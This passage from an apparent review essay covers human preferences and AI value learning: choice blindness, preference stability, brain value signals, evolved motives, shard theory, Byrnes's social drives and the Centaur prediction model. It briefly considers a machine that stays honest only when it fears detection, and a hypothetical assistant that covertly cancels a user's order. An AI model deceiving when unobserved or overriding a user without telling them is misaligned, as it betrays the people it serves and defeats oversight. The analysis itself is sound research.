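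The basic result has replicated well. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in Singapore reported 16.9% of the swaps in a computerised version, compared with 13% in the original. They also came to like the faces they were led to believe they had chosen, but the change lasted minutes, not days or weeks. Other researchers have found choice blindness in shopping, moral judgements and reports of medical symptoms.

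Researchers now disagree about what the result means. A person may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested for this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. They had 64 people choose between photographs, and later showed them the wrong one in 8 of 30 trials. People's pupils widened more after a swap whether or not they reported it, and they later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Some of the original participants may have been too polite or too unsure to object.

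Grassi and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it conclusive. A wider pupil shows that something registered, but the person may not have known what it was. Some of their comparisons also used as few as 11 people. Still, the results make it hard to infer that people have no idea what they chose just because they say nothing. A preference between two similar faces, formed in a few seconds, is also probably among the weakest preferences people have.

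A 2012 version of the experiment that tested moral views is harder to dismiss. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people mark how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them on the form. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Politeness may explain part of this too, and so may careless reading, but the result is still a reason not to treat a single answer to a moral question as a fixed value.

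### What stays the same for months and years

The experiments on bets and photographs test whether answers agree within a session. To find out whether preferences last, researchers ask the same people again much later. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of the adults repeated the measures six months later. In some measures people described themselves, in others they reported on activities such as smoking, and the rest were games and lotteries for money.

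People's descriptions of themselves had a common factor, a general willingness to take risks, which was highly stable over the six months. It was related to the risks people said they took in daily life, but only weakly related to what they did in the games. The games were the less stable measure here, although economists have often preferred them because people play them for real money.

A larger analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, published in 2025, reached a similar conclusion from data on almost 580,000 people. Self-reports were more stable than behaviour in games, though this varied with people's age and the kind of risk. Different measures also agreed so poorly with one another that the researchers questioned whether they measure the same thing. A woman may consistently describe herself as cautious, yet be careful only with money and reckless on a bicycle. Her self-description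 can be stable partly because she remembers how she sees herself.

Broad values seem to last as well. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another on values such as openness to change. But if everybody became more attached to tradition by the same amount, their relative positions would stay the same even though their values had changed. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that priorities do shift over a lifetime, from novelty and approval in adolescence towards close relationships in old age. An assistant that serves someone for decades would have to adjust to such changes.

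The same review reports that making a choice can change what a person prefers, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. This helps reconcile the two bodies of evidence, because asking people what they prefer is most likely to create a preference when they had little or none before, as with the faces.

Economists score how closely a person's choices fit a single set of preferences, but these scores may be too unreliable to sort people into those with consistent preferences, whose choices an assistant can trust, and those without. Nitsch (2022) found that individual scores had low reliability, so a user who looks very consistent this week may not look so next month. The paper replicated this finding in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total.

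### Whether the brain contains a scale of value

If people's answers depend on the question, an AI system might try to read their preferences from brain activity instead. It would need to find a signal that corresponds to how much a person wants each option. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad's *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006) is the classic evidence that such a signal exists. They recorded single neurons in a region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

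When a monkey was as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, some of the neurons fired at about the same rate for both offers, and faster for larger amounts of either juice. Their firing didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to look. They seemed to represent the value of both juices on one scale, as prices do for goods in a shop.

If human brains have such a scale and a machine could read it, an assistant could compare how much a person values cake and fruit without asking, but this wouldn't show that the ranking existed beforehand. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* cites evidence that the brain assembles these values from several inputs while it makes the decision. If thinking about a price draws attention to the prize, the brain signal may change too. A recording of the student with the two bets might then favour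 the long shot while he was pricing them and the safe bet while he was choosing between them. The assistant would have more detailed data but face the same contradiction.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain may not normally compute a single value for each option. An animal can instead learn directly which action to take in which situation, or compare options one feature at a time. An observer could still calculate values that fit the animal's choices, and the activity of many neurons would correlate with those values because the neurons respond to related things, such as how much attention an option attracts. Neither the fit nor the correlation would therefore show that the brain computes those values.

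Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues have since shown that electrical stimulation of the region can bias monkeys' choices, which answers the objection that its activity merely accompanies choice. This doesn't establish a common scale, because stimulation could also bias choices by interfering with a comparison of separate features. The monkeys also chose repeatedly between familiar juices. Even if they had a scale for juice, a person considering an unfamiliar job in another city may have no comparable scale.

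If Hayden and Niv are right, an assistant that used recordings of a person's brain would find habits, comparisons and learned responses, and its designers would have to decide how to turn them into a ranking of options. The recordings could still help the assistant predict what the person will do.

### Wanting without liking

Even a clear signal of what people want might not show what they would enjoy. Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are distinct processes in the brain comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, which gives researchers a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on what the animal chooses. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they still showed as much apparent pleasure as before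 when sugar touched their tongues.

Conversely, raising dopamine makes animals work harder for sugar without making them appear to enjoy it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson use this to explain why people with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. There is some doubt about how to interpret rats' facial reactions, but many experiments using different methods have found that wanting and enjoyment can change separately.

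An assistant that could detect only how much the woman wanted cake at eleven at night would probably predict her order very well. It might also mistake a strong craving for a strong preference and send a bigger cake. If it could detect her enjoyment too, it might learn that the fourth slice gives her almost no pleasure, which would be useful. It couldn't learn from either signal how much she cares about her health, because that concern needn't feel like a craving or a pleasure. The innate drives behind such signals are only one source of what people value.

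### Which preferences an AI system needs

The evidence best supports a division between broad values, which often last for years, and particular choices, which can depend on how the question is asked. The division isn't sharp, because choices between simple bets are fairly consistent when people only have to choose, and the reversed moral statements show that answers about broad matters can be weakly held. Broad values also leave much undecided. In the survey answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people often wanted an AI system to behave one way by default and another way on request, and a list of their values wouldn't be enough to determine which applied.

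A grocery assistant can do most of its work even if the woman has no settled preferences. If her choice between two brands of rice depends on which one she sees first, she loses little by getting either. The assistant only has to notice the few choices, such as the cake, that bear on something she has cared about for a long time.

Companies that train chatbots on comparisons need raters whose choices are consistent. Loomes and Pogrebna's results are encouraging, though bets are much simpler to compare than essays. The results also suggest caution about combining comparisons with separate scores for each response. If raters score a response by its most impressive feature but choose between responses for other reasons, no single reward function will fit both kinds of data.

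Governments face a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay for public projects. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that relying on stated values could lead governments to prioritise projects that citizens would reject in a direct choice. An AI system running such surveys for a city would have to ask in more than one way and report any disagreement between the answers.

An AI system that manages someone's savings needs information about her attitude to risk and how it applies to particular investments. Her own description of her attitude is probably a better guide to it than her choices in a quick lottery game. To find out how it applies to a particular investment, the system could present the same plan to her as a chance of loss, as a range of incomes and as a choice between two retirements. If her answers agree, the system has reason to act on them. If they don't, she hasn't made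 up her mind, and the system should keep her money somewhere she can easily move it.

Armstrong's plan to build one utility function for a whole life depends most heavily on people having settled preferences. He keeps his questions short so that they don't create preferences, but "Which bet would you rather play?" and "What is the least you would sell it for?" are both short, and they produce opposite rankings. The plan involves millions of such questions, most of them answered by predicting what the person would say, so their wording could determine much of what the system concludes she wants.

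## What evolved motivation says about human values

If the wording of a question can change what people say they want, evidence that doesn't depend on their answers would help. Some researchers look for it in evolution. People everywhere feel hunger, fear and affection, and many other animals behave as if they do too. If human values come from this shared inheritance, programmers could give an AI system a description of it at the start and let the system learn the rest by observing people.

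In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They would have an AI system begin with the mammalian values. They imagine a domestic robot that cooks for a family and correctly works out that the family's pet would be nutritious, without having been told what the pet means to them. If the robot had expected from the start that people form attachments, it would at least have had a reason to check how the family felt about the pet.

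### Seven systems that mammals share

Sarma and Hay take their account of mammalian values from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals. Panksepp and Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share. Their circuits lie mostly below the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which is large in humans.

| System | What it leads an animal to do | How it tends to feel |
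|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and look for food, shelter or company | Good or bad, depending on what prompted the search |
| Rage | Attack a particular threat | Usually bad, though winning can feel good |
| Fear | Freeze at first, then perhaps flee or fight | Bad |
| Lust | Court and mate | Bad if it goes unsatisfied |
| Care | Look after its young and others it is attached to | Very good |
| Panic/grief | Try to get back to its companions after a separation | Very bad |
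| Play | Play-fight and take turns at winning | Good |

The systems work together. Panic/grief drives a lost puppy back to its mother, and care makes looking after the puppy rewarding for her. Human cognition greatly extends what can trigger these systems. A student can feel something like the puppy's distress about a mother who is safe in another country, and a phone call can relieve it.

The list leaves out some obvious motives, including hunger. Panksepp left hunger out because he classed it, like thirst, as a bodily need, separate from the emotions. An AI system that helps people buy groceries would therefore need to account for motives that aren't on the list.

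Sarma and Hay hope that a shared base would also make human conflicts easier to resolve. In their example, one friend wants an Indian restaurant and the other wants an Italian one. The first really wants spicy food and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. Sarma and Hay suggest that some conflicts between cultures may be like this, and that a capable enough AI system might find solutions that people miss.

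Understanding people's underlying motives can probably help resolve some conflicts. But shared drives can also cause conflict, as when two stags want the same doe. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, point out that natural selection regularly sets social animals against each other over food, mates, territory and status. In these cases, knowing the underlying motives doesn't produce an option that satisfies both sides.

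Sarma and Hay say that mammalian values are not the same as human values. The later version of their scheme in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) includes more of what is distinctively human. It starts with the reward systems that mammals share, perhaps including curiosity, and adds those that humans have elaborated, for instance through storytelling, gift-giving and group membership. It then adds what people have concluded by thinking about their values and passed on through culture.

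### What a better starting point would save

The practical reason to start with mammalian values is that an AI system could then learn from fewer examples. This matters most for a system that acts while it is still learning, because its early mistakes affect people.

Suppose a robot has to find out whether a family regards an animal as a companion or as food. Each relevant observation, such as seeing the animal asleep on a bed, triples the odds of the right answer. The robot acts only when the odds reach 729 to 1. If it starts with even odds, it needs six observations, because 3⁶ is 729. If it starts with odds of 27 to 1 that the animal is a companion, it needs only three.

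On a farm where the family is raising the animal for food, the same starting point slows the robot down. It needs three observations to get back to even odds and then another six, nine in all. The better the starting model, the fewer observations the robot needs.

The seven systems also can't provide the 27 to 1 ratio. They give reason to expect that people will become attached to somebody or something, but not that a family will become attached to a dog rather than a pig, since both are mammals and people in different places treat them differently. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that the line between pets and food is far from obvious, and that on a farm one animal may be both. So in their example, most of what the robot needs to know comes from culture.

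Sarma and Hay suggest testing their hypothesis by inferring reward functions from videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the results. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to other mammals as well as to people, so the researchers would have to assume something about how well each animal pursues what it wants.

### Doubts about the foundation

Scientists disagree about whether Panksepp's scheme is right. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) describes positions ranging from the view that emotions are evolved programs humans inherited along with other mammals to the view that people mostly construct their emotions by using concepts learned from others to interpret what is happening to them.

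The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends the second position. She also argues that much of the animal research may rest on doubtful interpretations of studies that don't generalise well. If stimulating part of a rat's brain makes the rat freeze, the experiment shows that a circuit there produces freezing. Showing that the rat is afraid, or that the same circuit produces what a person calls fear, takes a further argument.

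Who is right may not matter much for predicting simple behaviour, because both sides can accept that freezing is inborn. It matters more for working out what someone wants. Suppose a woman's heart races before she goes on stage. An assistant that took this as a sure sign of inborn fear might help her get out of the performance. But if a racing heart can be fear or excitement depending on how she understands it, the assistant would have to find out which she feels.

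Sarma and colleagues worry more broadly that many published findings in psychology and biology don't hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. In 2018 they called this "a key obstacle" to their programme. They propose identifying the findings on which a whole body of work depends and testing those again first, and they set up a public project to collect suggestions. This is sensible but would settle only part of the dispute. Repeating the rat experiment would show whether the rat reliably freezes, but Barrett objects to what people infer from the freezing. Sarma and colleagues accept that some controversies call for debate among experts instead.

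### Values built from simple rewards

Even if Panksepp's list is roughly right, it leaves open how an inborn system for care turns into something like a wish to be a good godmother. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an answer in 2022, which they call shard theory. On this account, people inherit fairly simple reward circuitry and learn their values from the rewards it produces. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the research centre in Berkeley where Turner worked, gives the example of a friendship:

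1. A woman tells a joke, and her friend smiles.
2. The smile activates her reward circuitry.
3. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as the decision to visit her friend or to tell the joke.
4. The next time her friend is nearby, these thoughts come more readily, and she is more likely to seek her friend's company.

Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on her decisions a shard. A shard is active only in some situations, so a person's values can differ from one situation to another. This fits the woman with the grocery app fairly well. Years of sugary rewards in the evening have made her quick to order cake at eleven at night, while other experiences have tied thoughts about her health to the morning. Shard theory would explain why her behaviour doesn't fit a single ranking, but it doesn't determine which shard the assistant should serve.

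Pope and Turner also argue that the genome can't attach a reward directly to most of the things people value. For example, it can't wire the concept of death to a circuit for fear. Small children don't have the concept, and in adults it involves many neurons, which differ depending on what each person has learned. A blink reflex is different because its circuit doesn't depend on any learned concept, and babies are born with it.

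Pope also argues from the size of the genome that people must learn most of what their brains contain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits of information, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 connections.

This shows that the genome can't list the connections one by one, but a short set of instructions can produce an elaborate structure. Genes don't specify the position of every cell in the heart either, yet hearts develop reliably. The genome's limited size is therefore compatible with a good deal of inborn organisation, as long as it follows from fairly compact rules.

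The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses the example of the heart to dispute the argument about death as well. Genes that happened to build better hearts spread, without evolution having to locate a finished heart and write it back into the genome. In the same way, he thinks, genes could spread because they made people avoid death, whether or not anyone can explain how they did it. He points out that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which protect them from death without requiring any concept of it.

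Miller is right that natural selection can favour avoiding death, and Pope and Turner don't deny it. They ask what selection builds into people to make them avoid death. Pain, hunger and a dislike of heights can keep a child alive for years before she learns that people die. She can then come to fear death because of what she already dislikes.

### What twins can and cannot show

Miller's main evidence against shard theory comes from research on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

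heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins' answers to a question about politics correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' answers correlate at 0.4, the heritability is twice the difference, or 40%. Genes account for 0.4 of the identical twins' 0.6 correlation, and the home they grew up in accounts for the other 0.2.

Miller's main figure comes from a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications, which found an average heritability of 49%. That average is a poor guide to values, because the traits range from metabolism to psychiatric conditions. His more specific figures are more useful. He puts the heritability of both political values and the main personality traits at about 40%, and reports that moral attitudes, religiosity and tastes in food are also heritable. The home people grow up in often explains surprisingly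 little of the differences between adults.

A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in people's politics, not that genes determine 40% of anybody's politics. The percentage can change even when the genes stay the same, because it also depends on how much variation comes from everything else. If genes contribute 2 units of variation and everything else contributes 3, heritability is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If schools became more alike and the other variation fell to 1.5 units, heritability would rise to 2 out of 3.5, or 57%.

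Most twin studies also take place within a single culture, as one of Miller's critics points out. If a whole country became more religious, all the twins in it would be affected, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the change. So culture could have a very large effect even though these studies find that family background matters little.

Heritability also doesn't measure what everybody inherits. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is very low, because people who have fewer have mostly lost them through accident or illness. Panksepp's seven systems are supposed to be universal, so twin studies can't confirm or refute them. If anything, Miller's figures count against starting an AI system with one shared base, because they suggest that people are born somewhat different.

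Pope replied that the figures were about what he would have expected, and that his own rough guess was 50%. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and one way they do so is through reward circuitry. People differ in how rewarding they find company, novelty or sugar, which could lead them to quite different values.

Miller also argued that genes do more than set up some simple circuitry before birth. If that were all they did, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

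Pope answers that reward acts throughout life. A program trained by reinforcement learning behaves randomly at first, so its reward function has no visible effect. The more it learns, the more closely its behaviour reflects the reward function. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, makes the same point about people. A girl whose temperament would make authoritarian politics appealing can't become an authoritarian if she has never heard the arguments. As an adult she meets more people and ideas, and has more chances to find the ones that suit her. Byrnes adds that the inborn rewards themselves change with age, most obviously at puberty.

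This is a convincing reply to the argument about age. It also means that researchers can't use heritability to decide between the two theories, since both predict it. They would have to trace how a particular genetic difference leads to a particular difference in values.

Miller suggests that AI systems could form a first guess about someone's values from her genome or her relatives' values. He then asks what a system should do if her stated values differ greatly from that guess. She may have outgrown her inherited inclinations, or propaganda may have turned her away from them, and her genome doesn't show which. A system that automatically favoured the genetic prediction would treat everything she had learned since birth as a mistake, a normative assumption that few people would accept about themselves.

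### Whether inborn motives need inborn concepts

Tooby and colleagues challenge simple accounts of inborn motivation from another direction. Their argument starts from Hume, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, but they use it to show that a lot must be inborn:

1. An animal's senses don't tell it what is good. The same man is one woman's husband and another's father, and nothing in his appearance says how either of them should feel about him.
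2. No amount of learning from the senses alone can therefore produce values, so something inborn has to assign them.
3. A value has to be the value of something, and the brain has to be able to recognise that thing.
4. Inborn motivation therefore requires some inborn concepts.

An evolved fear of snakes, for example, requires the brain to recognise snakes by their shape and movement. The brain also has to estimate how far a snake is from something that matters, such as a child, and treat greater distances as better. It then has to weigh the result against other aims, or a mother would never approach a python to free her child from its coils. Tooby and colleagues conclude that animals need some common scale for such comparisons, but Hayden and Niv dispute this.

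The first two steps are strong, and shard theory accepts them, since it too begins with inborn rewards. The dispute is about how many inborn rewards there are. Tooby and colleagues think there must be many, because the standards for choosing well in one part of life are useless in another. Flavour, for example, helps people choose food but not friends. They also argue that evolution couldn't have produced one general-purpose device for maximising reproduction, because what counts as success with food, danger, children and rivals is too different.

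Experience doesn't seem to explain some fears. Children in American cities often become afraid of snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely of cars, stoves and stairs, which are much more likely to hurt them. If children learned their fears simply from the dangers around them, this pattern would be reversed.

The third and fourth steps prove less than the word "concept" suggests. Tooby and colleagues say that an inborn concept can contain very little. The brain may need only one reliable cue to pick out the right things, and experience can fill in the rest. For snakes, the cue might be a long, thin shape that slithers. An adult has learned everything else she knows about snakes, from venom to the Garden of Eden.

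This brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. Tooby and colleagues count a crude detector connected to a reward as an inborn concept, while Pope and Turner count it as simple reward circuitry. The two sides would still expect different numbers of these detectors. That number would matter a great deal to an engineer who wanted to copy human motivation, because it determines how much she has to specify.

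Crude detectors are also more plausible for some things than others. The tongue can detect sugar, and the eye can detect a slithering shape. But there is no simple cue for what delights a woman when she hears that her sister has got a job.

### How a drive could reach a learned idea

Byrnes has worked on this problem for several years. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system with two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds up a person's knowledge, plans and habits. The steering subsystem contains the person's innate drives and supplies the rewards. These rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, according to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, his short 2025 essay outlining the general idea.

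Evolution can build the steering subsystem in detail, because it doesn't depend on what a person learns. Byrnes guesses that a description of it would take thousands of lines of code, and that everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. But the steering subsystem doesn't understand language and has no idea what a job is. Byrnes's account of how it could reward the woman for her sister's news goes roughly like this:

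1. The steering subsystem has inborn detectors for signs of another person, such as faces, voices, a human way of walking and gentle touch.
2. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict, from whatever is on her mind, when these detectors are about to respond.
3. After enough experience, merely thinking about her sister sets off the prediction. The steering subsystem now has a signal that she has a person in mind, even though her sister is nowhere near.
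4. Similar predictors learn to anticipate feelings such as pleasure and distress. When she imagines how pleased her sister must be, the signals for a person and for pleasure arrive together, and the steering subsystem responds with a reward.

This avoids the problem that Pope and Turner raised about death. The genome only has to fix what each predictor is for, and experience determines which thoughts trigger it, so the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent her sister.

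Byrnes uses the mechanism to explain four social drives, two directed at friends and two at enemies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers which of them to give to an AI system.

| Drive | What is rewarding | What it leads to in people | Would he copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Thinking that a friend is happy | Compassion | Yes |
| Approval Reward | Thinking that a friend is pleased with you | Helpfulness, pride, respect for norms, status-seeking | Yes |
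| Schadenfreude Reward | Thinking that an enemy is suffering | Wishing enemies harm | No |
| Provocation Reward | Thinking that an enemy is annoyed with you | Picking fights | No |

Byrnes calls his account of the neuroscience a sketch. He reached it largely by reasoning about what kind of circuit would work, and he says it needs data on how the relevant neurons are connected, along with other experiments. His starting point, that the brain works by reinforcement learning, is also controversial. When a reader asked whether neuroscientists in general accept it, he replied that it depends heavily on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning.

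Byrnes's account explains how an inborn drive could become connected to a learned idea, which most theories of motivation don't attempt. But a circuit that could produce sympathy may not be the one people have. Several circuits might produce much the same behaviour, and Byrnes would need evidence from the brain to tell them apart.

### Which drives to give a machine

Byrnes is concerned with a kind of AI that nobody is known to have built, which would learn from rewards much as a brain does. He thinks its designers would have to choose its reward function with great care. A program that earns a point for winning a board game becomes very good at winning, but if someone changes a single sign in its reward function, it learns to lose instead.

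He doesn't want to copy human drives wholesale. When they produce good behaviour, they do so in someone who has a human body and grows up at human speed among other people, none of which would be true of a machine. They also produce bloodlust and teenage angst, which would be unwelcome in a powerful machine.

Sympathy Reward is dangerous by itself. A machine that cared only about how happy people felt might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. People who want their friends' approval learn to respect what others want and to take pride in being honest. They often stay honest even when nobody is watching, because dishonesty would damage their self-image.

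But Approval Reward also makes people seek status, which is one of the traits Byrnes would like to leave out. He would have to keep Approval Reward and control what the machine comes to take pride in, because status-seeking doesn't come from a separate drive that he could delete, as schadenfreude does.

Byrnes describes two ways in which people come to take pride in something. A girl might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children she admires know it too. Or she might love the films so much that knowing about them gradually becomes part of who she is. Byrnes tentatively favours the second route for machines. He hopes it could produce something like an argumentative nerd, who loves working out the truth and tells people about it whether or not they want to hear it.

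The machine would also need the right idea of who counts as a friend. It might care about people as little as most people care about bacteria if its detectors were too strict, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too loose. The robot had the same problem with the family pet. Humans learn who counts partly through their upbringing, and they don't all reach the same answer.

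Byrnes is most torn about power. He admits that when he is tempted to lie, he often imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. If that is what keeps people honest, it might not restrain a machine that predicted no chance of being caught. Training can't easily fix this, because in practice it penalizes only the lies that somebody detects.

On the other hand, people can be guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. They can also stay fairly decent after decades in power. Byrnes's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for 30 years. Byrnes was undecided for a long time about which of these considerations should win. Human history can't settle the question, because even the most powerful ruler has needed other people's cooperation.

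### Why evolution's "goal" is not what people want

Byrnes uses evolution as a source of ideas for engineering. Roger Dearnaley, who also writes about AI alignment, goes further and proposes using evolutionary psychology to define human values. The science that explains why people have their motives and moral intuitions would also determine what an AI system is supposed to serve.

Using evolutionary psychology has an advantage over relying on behaviour alone. It makes it extremely implausible that people want the opposite of what their behaviour suggests, because natural selection is very unlikely to produce a creature that wants to starve and freeze, and eats and keeps warm only by mistake.

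Dearnaley concedes that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering, or incomplete ranking, of outcomes. Nearly everyone's intuitions favour a healthy child over a sick one, but they don't determine whether a city should spend its money on a concert hall or on shorter waiting times for hip operations. Cases like the second make up a large part of politics, and an AI system would need something else to settle them, such as a vote or a negotiation.

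A cruder way to derive values from evolution is to argue that people really want to reproduce, because natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. An assistant built on this idea might cancel a woman's order for contraceptives without telling her, because on this view the order is a mistake about how to get what she wants.

The idea that people ultimately want to pass on their genes confuses why people have a motive with what they want. Selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed sex and cared about their children, because these feelings usually led to descendants. It didn't have to give them a wish for descendants, and the argument of Tooby and colleagues against a general device for maximising reproduction suggests that it couldn't have relied on one. People can therefore satisfy these feelings without reproducing. Adoptive parents who love their children know they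 aren't passing on their genes by raising them, and few people would say they are making a mistake.

An assistant that assumed people want as many descendants as possible couldn't discover its mistake by observing them. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, people's behaviour is compatible with everyone having this goal and most being very bad at achieving it, in which case nearly everything people care about would be an error.

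Even an inherited drive may be a poor guide to what someone wants, because it evolved in different conditions. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce, but it is much less useful to someone who can have a chocolate cake delivered in half an hour.

Culture also changes values, and much faster than genes can. Many people once accepted slavery, and within a few generations most of their descendants considered it an atrocity. Inherited sympathy probably contributed to this change, but slaveholders had inherited it too. People mostly changed their view of whom it applied to. An AI system that modelled only inherited sympathy could not have determined whether a society accepted slavery or condemned it.

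Sarma and Hay allow for culture, but they suggest that an AI system might find some customs unnecessary once it had solved the problems that gave rise to them. If it had made food plentiful, it might drop norms that made sense only when people were fighting to survive. Some norms would deserve to be dropped, but people often keep a custom for reasons unrelated to its origin. Someone who fasts for religious reasons, for example, would object if her assistant stopped reminding her to fast because food had become plentiful.

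The woman's craving for cake and her wish to eat less sugar both have inherited and cultural origins. The wish may draw on a fear of illness, care for children who depend on her, or a desire for other people's approval, all of which she inherited. The craving is for chocolate cake, which her ancestors on the savannah never ate. The grocery assistant therefore shouldn't side with the craving because it seems more authentic, or with the wish because it seems more civilised.

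## How well current AI systems predict and act on what people want

Current AI systems are fairly good at predicting people in general and rather poor at predicting individuals. A program can predict a shopper's grocery orders without any theory of where her craving for cake comes from, but to serve her, it also has to work out what she wants and act on it. Companies often train these systems on clicks and ratings, which may not reflect what people want, and a system that understands a request may still not comply with it.

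### Predicting choices in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues describe Centaur, a language model meant to predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on the text. A typical text describes two slot machines, lists what a participant has chosen and won so far, and stops just before her next choice, which Centaur has to predict.

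Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new people by keeping a tenth of the participants out of the training data. They scored it by averaging −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% (e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64). The table converts the main scores in the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
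|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, after training without any three-machine games | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

The specialised models are psychologists' theories of particular tasks, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. The logic problems were based on a law school admission test. If each had the usual five answer choices, guessing would have scored about 20%, so Centaur's 19% is no better than guessing.

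Namazova and colleagues mainly object that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the payout rates swap. A player will usually stay with the first machine for a few more rounds and then change. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right on most rounds, because she rarely changes. But if the program plays by itself, repeating its own last choice, it will tend to stay with the first machine long after the swap.

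When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and on some runs it never changed machines. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting the next choice but changed machines more convincingly. The researchers compared play in this game with a simple learning formula, not with real people. In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

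Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on the second game. They reported that it won about as many points as people, 54.1 on average compared with 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Players can reach similar totals by playing differently, but the two teams' findings about exploration are hard to reconcile.

Other critics question how Centaur makes its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, consider its understanding of instructions a fundamental limitation. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that it may not need to understand the tasks to make its predictions. According to Science (2025), sceptics also complain that it can recall far more digits than any human and respond faster.

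These faults would matter in an assistant. If the woman gave up cake because her doctor told her she had diabetes, an assistant that mostly predicted more of the same would still predict that she would choose cake. Its record could still be excellent, because predicting the same as last week had been right for years.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism and so models behaviour without modelling cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about inferring a human-like mind from human-like choices. Namazova and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as its behaviour is realistic.

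Centaur can also help researchers explain people's choices. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose how people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The proposed rule was that people take the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but this rule had not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the two considerations fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends the idea by using Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories, then testing them on experiments with real people. According to its title, such theories can generalise to humans.

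Inverse reinforcement learning could use a readable rule of this kind as its human model. Centaur's predictions alone would not be enough, because even if they were perfect, they would only amount to Christiano's complete table of behaviour.

### Predicting one particular person

The grocery assistant serves one woman, so it has to account for how she differs from other people. Researchers have tried to capture such differences with digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

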